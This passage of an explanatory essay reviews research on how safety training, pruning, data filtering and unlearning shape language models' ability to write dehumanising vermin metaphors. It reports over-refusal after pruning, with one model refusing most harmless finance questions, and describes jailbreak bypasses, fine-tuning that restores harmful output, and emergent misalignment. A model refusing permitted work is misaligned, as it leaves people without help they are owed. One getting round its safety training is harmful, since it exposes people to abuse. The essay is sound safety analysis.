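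It is less clear how far the result applies to current assistants. GPT-2 learned to prefer polite continuations, not to refuse requests. Also, much of the toxicity in the study was swearing, which developers have less reason to suppress than vermin metaphors.

### Facts, truth and refusal after tuning

If a model has learned that Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis cockroaches, that is a factual association like any other. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to simple facts when developers turn a base model into an assistant, working mainly with the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

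Their method used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They recorded the model's internal activity while it processed the true statement. Then they gave it the false one and replaced its activity at a single word and layer with the recorded activity from the true one. For each replacement they measured how strongly the model now favoured the answer "true":

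M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

A large value indicates that the model holds or uses the relevant fact at that location. The researchers mapped these values separately for the base model and the assistant. In the Llama family, the correlation between the two maps was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Part of this agreement comes from the method, which sets the lower half of the scale to zero in both maps, but the maps also look nearly identical.

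Activity copied from the base model into the assistant usually worked, while activity copied from the assistant into the base model often failed. Tuning had therefore kept the old representations usable and added new ones. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same. The direction associated with refusal changed more, and the base model's version of it had little effect in the assistant.

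These results suggest that refusal training would leave a model's knowledge of *inyenzi* mostly intact. The evidence is indirect, because Du and colleagues tested facts about cities, numbers and Spanish words, which developers don't train assistants to refuse to discuss.

A researcher could use the direction for truth to check whether a model represents "The islanders are rats" as true, but the result would be poor evidence of endorsement. The sentence is literally false, and most people who use such metaphors know that. Even if Smith is right that some of them literally believe in a subhuman essence, a model could represent the sentence as false and still produce it as an expression of contempt.

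*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training changes the beginning of an answer most and leaves later parts closer to the base model, although the base model's preferences that persist are mostly about formatting and common words.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues asked which weights a safety-trained model needs to write harmful answers. They removed weights and checked what the model could no longer do. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, all safety-tuned.

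They began with 412 harmful requests and collected answers from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled. For each pair they calculated the loss, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable:

L = −log p(answer | request)

They then gave every weight W in the network a score:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small increase in the weight. Setting the weight to zero would change the loss by about −I, where I is the score. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.02. Its score is −0.01, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer slightly less probable. A strongly negative score therefore indicates that a weight helps the model write harmful answers. The researchers averaged the scores over all the requests.

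Many of these weights might also be needed for ordinary writing. To find out, the team calculated scores on a second dataset of harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction could be important. They removed only the weights that ranked high for harmful answers and did not rank high for harmless ones:

removed weights = top q for harmful answers − top p for harmless answers

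The fractions q and p control how many weights go into each set, and the researchers chose them using separate test requests. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

The test of the pruned models used new requests in five categories, including hate speech, and several ways of bypassing refusals. An automatic classifier called StrongREJECT scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell in all three models. Under the strongest combination of bypasses, Llama's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of the measured harm remained. Under several weaker combinations, the reduction was above 90%. General abilities changed little, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

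Removing weights that the researchers had identified using only malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech. This is the most relevant result for dehumanising metaphors. Malware requests don't mention lice or plagues, so these weights are unlikely to store vermin vocabulary. They seem to support something more general that a model needs to produce many kinds of content that developers train it to refuse.

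### Recognition without production

If the removed weights held the models' knowledge of harmful subjects, pruning should also have made the models worse at recognising and explaining harm. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking the models whether a request was harmful and why. The table gives results for two models. All rows except the last come from tests in which the researchers bypassed refusals.

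| Test | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Pruning reduced the ability to write harmful answers far more than it reduced recognition and explanation. This supports treating knowledge and ability as separate in a model, and it fits the researchers' view that refusal blocks abilities the model still has. But a pruned model would make a poor moderator. It refused nearly every request for an explanation unless its refusal was bypassed, and Llama wrongly called almost a third of harmless requests harmful.

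Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers. Thirty examples could hardly have taught a model everything it needed for five categories of harm, so most of the content must have survived the pruning. But some answers had the form of a harmful response without the substance, such as a numbered list with no usable steps.

One of the printed examples also shows that an automatic score can rate condemnation as more harmful than praise. The request was for a poem about the positive aspects of the genocide committed during the Second World War. After fine-tuning and with a bypass, the unpruned model praised the genocide and received a harmfulness score of 0.36, while the pruned model condemned it as a crime and received 0.47. A count of vermin metaphors based on this classifier could contain the same kind of error.

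### What alignment training changes

Orgad and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. For each model, they looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered its score on a set of trivia questions by no more than five percentage points. A large reduction means that the weights for harmful answers are easy to separate from the rest.

| Model | Reduction under a milder bypass | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
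|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 47.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-tuned | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, safety-tuned | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 37.1% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, after example conversations | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 99.1% | 72.8% |

In the Llama and OLMo families, the separation is much weaker in the base model. Qwen's base model is an exception, but it refused or added warnings in 48% of cases before pruning, so its pretraining data probably included examples of such behaviour. In OLMo, training on example conversations produced a separation, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers disabled refusals. The separation persisted without refusals only after preference training.

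Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for harmful answers are easier to isolate after safety training than before, which counts against the idea that the training only masks an unchanged network. The change seems to go deeper than refusal, even though the model can still write the harmful text. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of further training in general, because they didn't control how the models were made.

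Their experiment shows that the removed weights are necessary for much of the harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. Keeping only those weights and setting all the others to zero would leave a model that can't write anything, since a hateful sentence also requires grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of the world. The researchers acknowledge this limit and don't claim to have found the whole mechanism.

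The study also includes no count of metaphors. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers with specific information that helps with a request, which makes sense for requests about malware or poison. A sentence calling the islanders rats contains no instructions, so a classifier of this kind could score it low even though it is plainly dehumanising. A researcher could check this by having the original and pruned models answer the same hate-speech requests and counting the vermin metaphors in both sets of answers.

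Emergent misalignment appears to depend on different weights from those that produce harmful answers. When the team pruned weights identified from one narrow dataset, such as bad medical advice, later fine-tuning on that dataset caused much less misalignment, and the benefit often extended to other datasets. Pruning the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally. This is consistent with OpenAI's proposal that a "toxic persona" feature drives emergent misalignment. The same vermin metaphor may therefore come from different weights in a jailbroken assistant than in a narrowly fine-tuned model.

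### Words behind a refusal

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models that refuse equally well can differ internally. It compared two copies of Qwen1.5 models in three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One copy received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training. After training, both copies had attack success rates close to zero.

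The researchers then translated each model's internal activity into a list of the 20 highest-ranked words at a given layer and point in its answer. They used a language model to judge whether each word was relevant to the request and whether it named a harmful goal or method. At all three model sizes, lists from the copy with the harmful history contained more of these words on average. The largest average gap, in the 4-billion-parameter model, was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists.

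That is a small difference, and its meaning is uncertain. For instance, the word "phishing" was readable in one model's internal activity while it refused a request, but a model has to represent phishing in some way to recognise that it should refuse. Yang and colleagues tried to separate harmful methods from the recognition of danger, but their judge was given only the request and the single word, without the model's answer, so it couldn't tell whether the model was preparing to use the idea or reject it. Their human check covered the words' relevance, not this distinction.

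The same ambiguity would affect a search for "rats" or "parasites" in a model's internal representations during a refusal. Finding the word would be decent evidence that the model has learned the metaphor, but the representation could as easily correspond to mentioning the metaphor as to using it to describe a group.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers retrained both copies on the same harmful examples, and the copy with the earlier exposure generally returned to harmful behaviour sooner. Two models that refuse equally often can therefore differ in how easily later training undoes their refusals. The study can't show what ordinary pretraining leaves in a model, because the researchers added the harmful history themselves. Its eight categories included abuse aimed at people's identity, but this was not among the three in which the gap was positive at every size.

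### Changing the pretraining data

Changing a model's pretraining data is a more direct way to test whether a metaphor came from pretraining. No one appears to have done this for vermin metaphors, but two experiments have done it for harmful text in general.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They rewrote moderately harmful pages in an educational style and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. They also produced "moral education" texts that explain why the material is harmful. After pretraining, every model received the same tuning, which included safety examples, and was then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

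| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags on harmful passages | 8.4% |

The mathematics problems serve as a control because they contained nothing harmful, yet they nearly quadrupled the attack success rate in the standard model. They can't have supplied the content of the harmful answers, so the model must already have been able to produce it. However, the test requests still named the harmful tasks, so part of the original objection still applies.

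With filtering alone, the model trained on only the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe material if its training data contains none. The five-point gap between the two models could also be partly chance. Either way, the result complicates the claim that harmful answers were already in the pretraining data, because this model's data supposedly included none of the harmful pages. The filter may have missed some, or the later tuning data may have supplied what was missing. The model may also have composed its answers from harmless knowledge, as it could with a metaphor about the islanders.

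Most of the improvement came from adding material. Rewriting, refusals and moral education together lowered the rate from 43.8% to 20.0%. The rest came from tags that mark harmful passages so that software can steer the model away from them. The drop from 38.8% to 8.4% should therefore not be attributed to cleaning the data.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added toxic text to the training data. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same amount of C4, the filtered web collection, and varied the share of added posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board from 0% to 25% of the data. Kilcher used the same board for GPT-4chan.

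Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions that stand for them must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. A value near 1 means the concept is almost indistinguishable from another, so suppressing it would damage the other too. In a very small artificial network, concepts that were rare in the training data started out more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. Li and colleagues expected the same for toxicity. Simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from a model's internal activity when the model's training data included 4chan posts.

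| 4chan share of pretraining data | Toxicity of base model | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 27.5 |

The scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, come from prompts in the ToxiGen dataset. The base model with 10% of 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, but it became considerably less toxic after preference training. On a second set of prompts, the 10% model's toxicity score fell from 46.1 to 13.0, while the clean model's barely changed. The 4chan text helped less with other kinds of tuning. After ordinary training on example conversations, the clean model scored 39.3 on ToxiGen and the 10% model scored 37.6.

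Li and colleagues treat C4 as clean, but Mendu and colleagues found that about 0.3% of its pages promote hate or violence, so the study compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot of it. The models are also very small by current standards, and the researchers measured toxicity in general, so the effect on vermin metaphors could be stronger or weaker. Training on more of these metaphors might help a model identify and avoid them more precisely, but this is a guess.

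This is in some tension with Yang and colleagues' result, because their models with a harmful history were easier to corrupt again, whereas Li and colleagues' models with toxic pretraining were easier to control. An important difference is that Yang and colleagues' models had practised complying with harmful requests, while Li and colleagues' had only read abusive posts. Li and colleagues also tested one type of attack. It succeeded about equally often against the clean model (80%) and the one with toxic pretraining (82%) when there was no further intervention. When they strongly suppressed toxicity inside the models, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, but with 200 prompts that gap could easily be chance. Fine-tuning both models on harmless data, as Maini and colleagues did, would show whether the extra control lasts.

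### The cost of removal

If developers removed all dehumanising metaphors from the training data to stop a model from producing them, the model would probably become worse at recognising them. Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data weakened models' ability to identify toxicity and lowered their scores on most kinds of question answering. Li and colleagues extended this work and found that adding toxic text had the opposite effect. A moderator's assistant trained on few examples of people being called lice is more likely to miss the comparison when a user makes it indirectly.

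Mendu and colleagues found that pages discussing hate far outnumber pages promoting it, so a crude filter that deletes every page containing a vermin metaphor would probably delete mostly histories, news reports and condemnations.

Rewriting preserves more, but it can lose the details that make history useful. Maini and colleagues reproduce a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version opens with a parent telling a child that some people "did very hurtful things" to others because of racism. This opening omits Duluth, the date and the souvenir trade. A similar rewrite of an article about *Kangura* might explain that propaganda is wrong but leave out the word *inyenzi*, so the model would not recognise the word in a broadcast.

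Labelling the text avoids this loss. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) kept toxic samples in the data and added a note to each about its toxicity. The best version reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61%, and the models became slightly better at detecting bias. Li and colleagues later tried the same approach on their small model. It cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but made almost no difference on the second set of prompts, so the benefit may depend heavily on the test.

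Removal after pretraining has to target the right thing. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested "unlearning", further training intended to make a model lose something it has learned. An approach designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxic writing by only 2% to 3%. One that targeted the internal directions associated with toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%, with limited loss of general knowledge. This is further evidence that knowing about abuse and producing it are partly separate in these models. It also suggests that deleting facts about propaganda would be an inefficient way to stop a model from writing it.

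Pruning can also make a model refuse harmless questions on related subjects. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful answers, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but often apologised first. This is probably because developers train assistants to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. Genocide is at least as closely related to hate speech as savings are to fraud, so a pruned assistant might also refuse to help a student with an essay on the Rwandan genocide.

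Translation is the hardest case because it requires writing the metaphor as well as understanding it. A moderator's assistant can recognise and label a vermin metaphor, and a history tutor can describe one. A translator working on evidence for a court has to write the sentence out in full, as harshly as the original, so an assistant that had lost the ability to write such sentences would fail. Developers therefore have good reason to reduce a model's tendency to assert these metaphors, but much less reason to remove its knowledge of them or its ability to write them.
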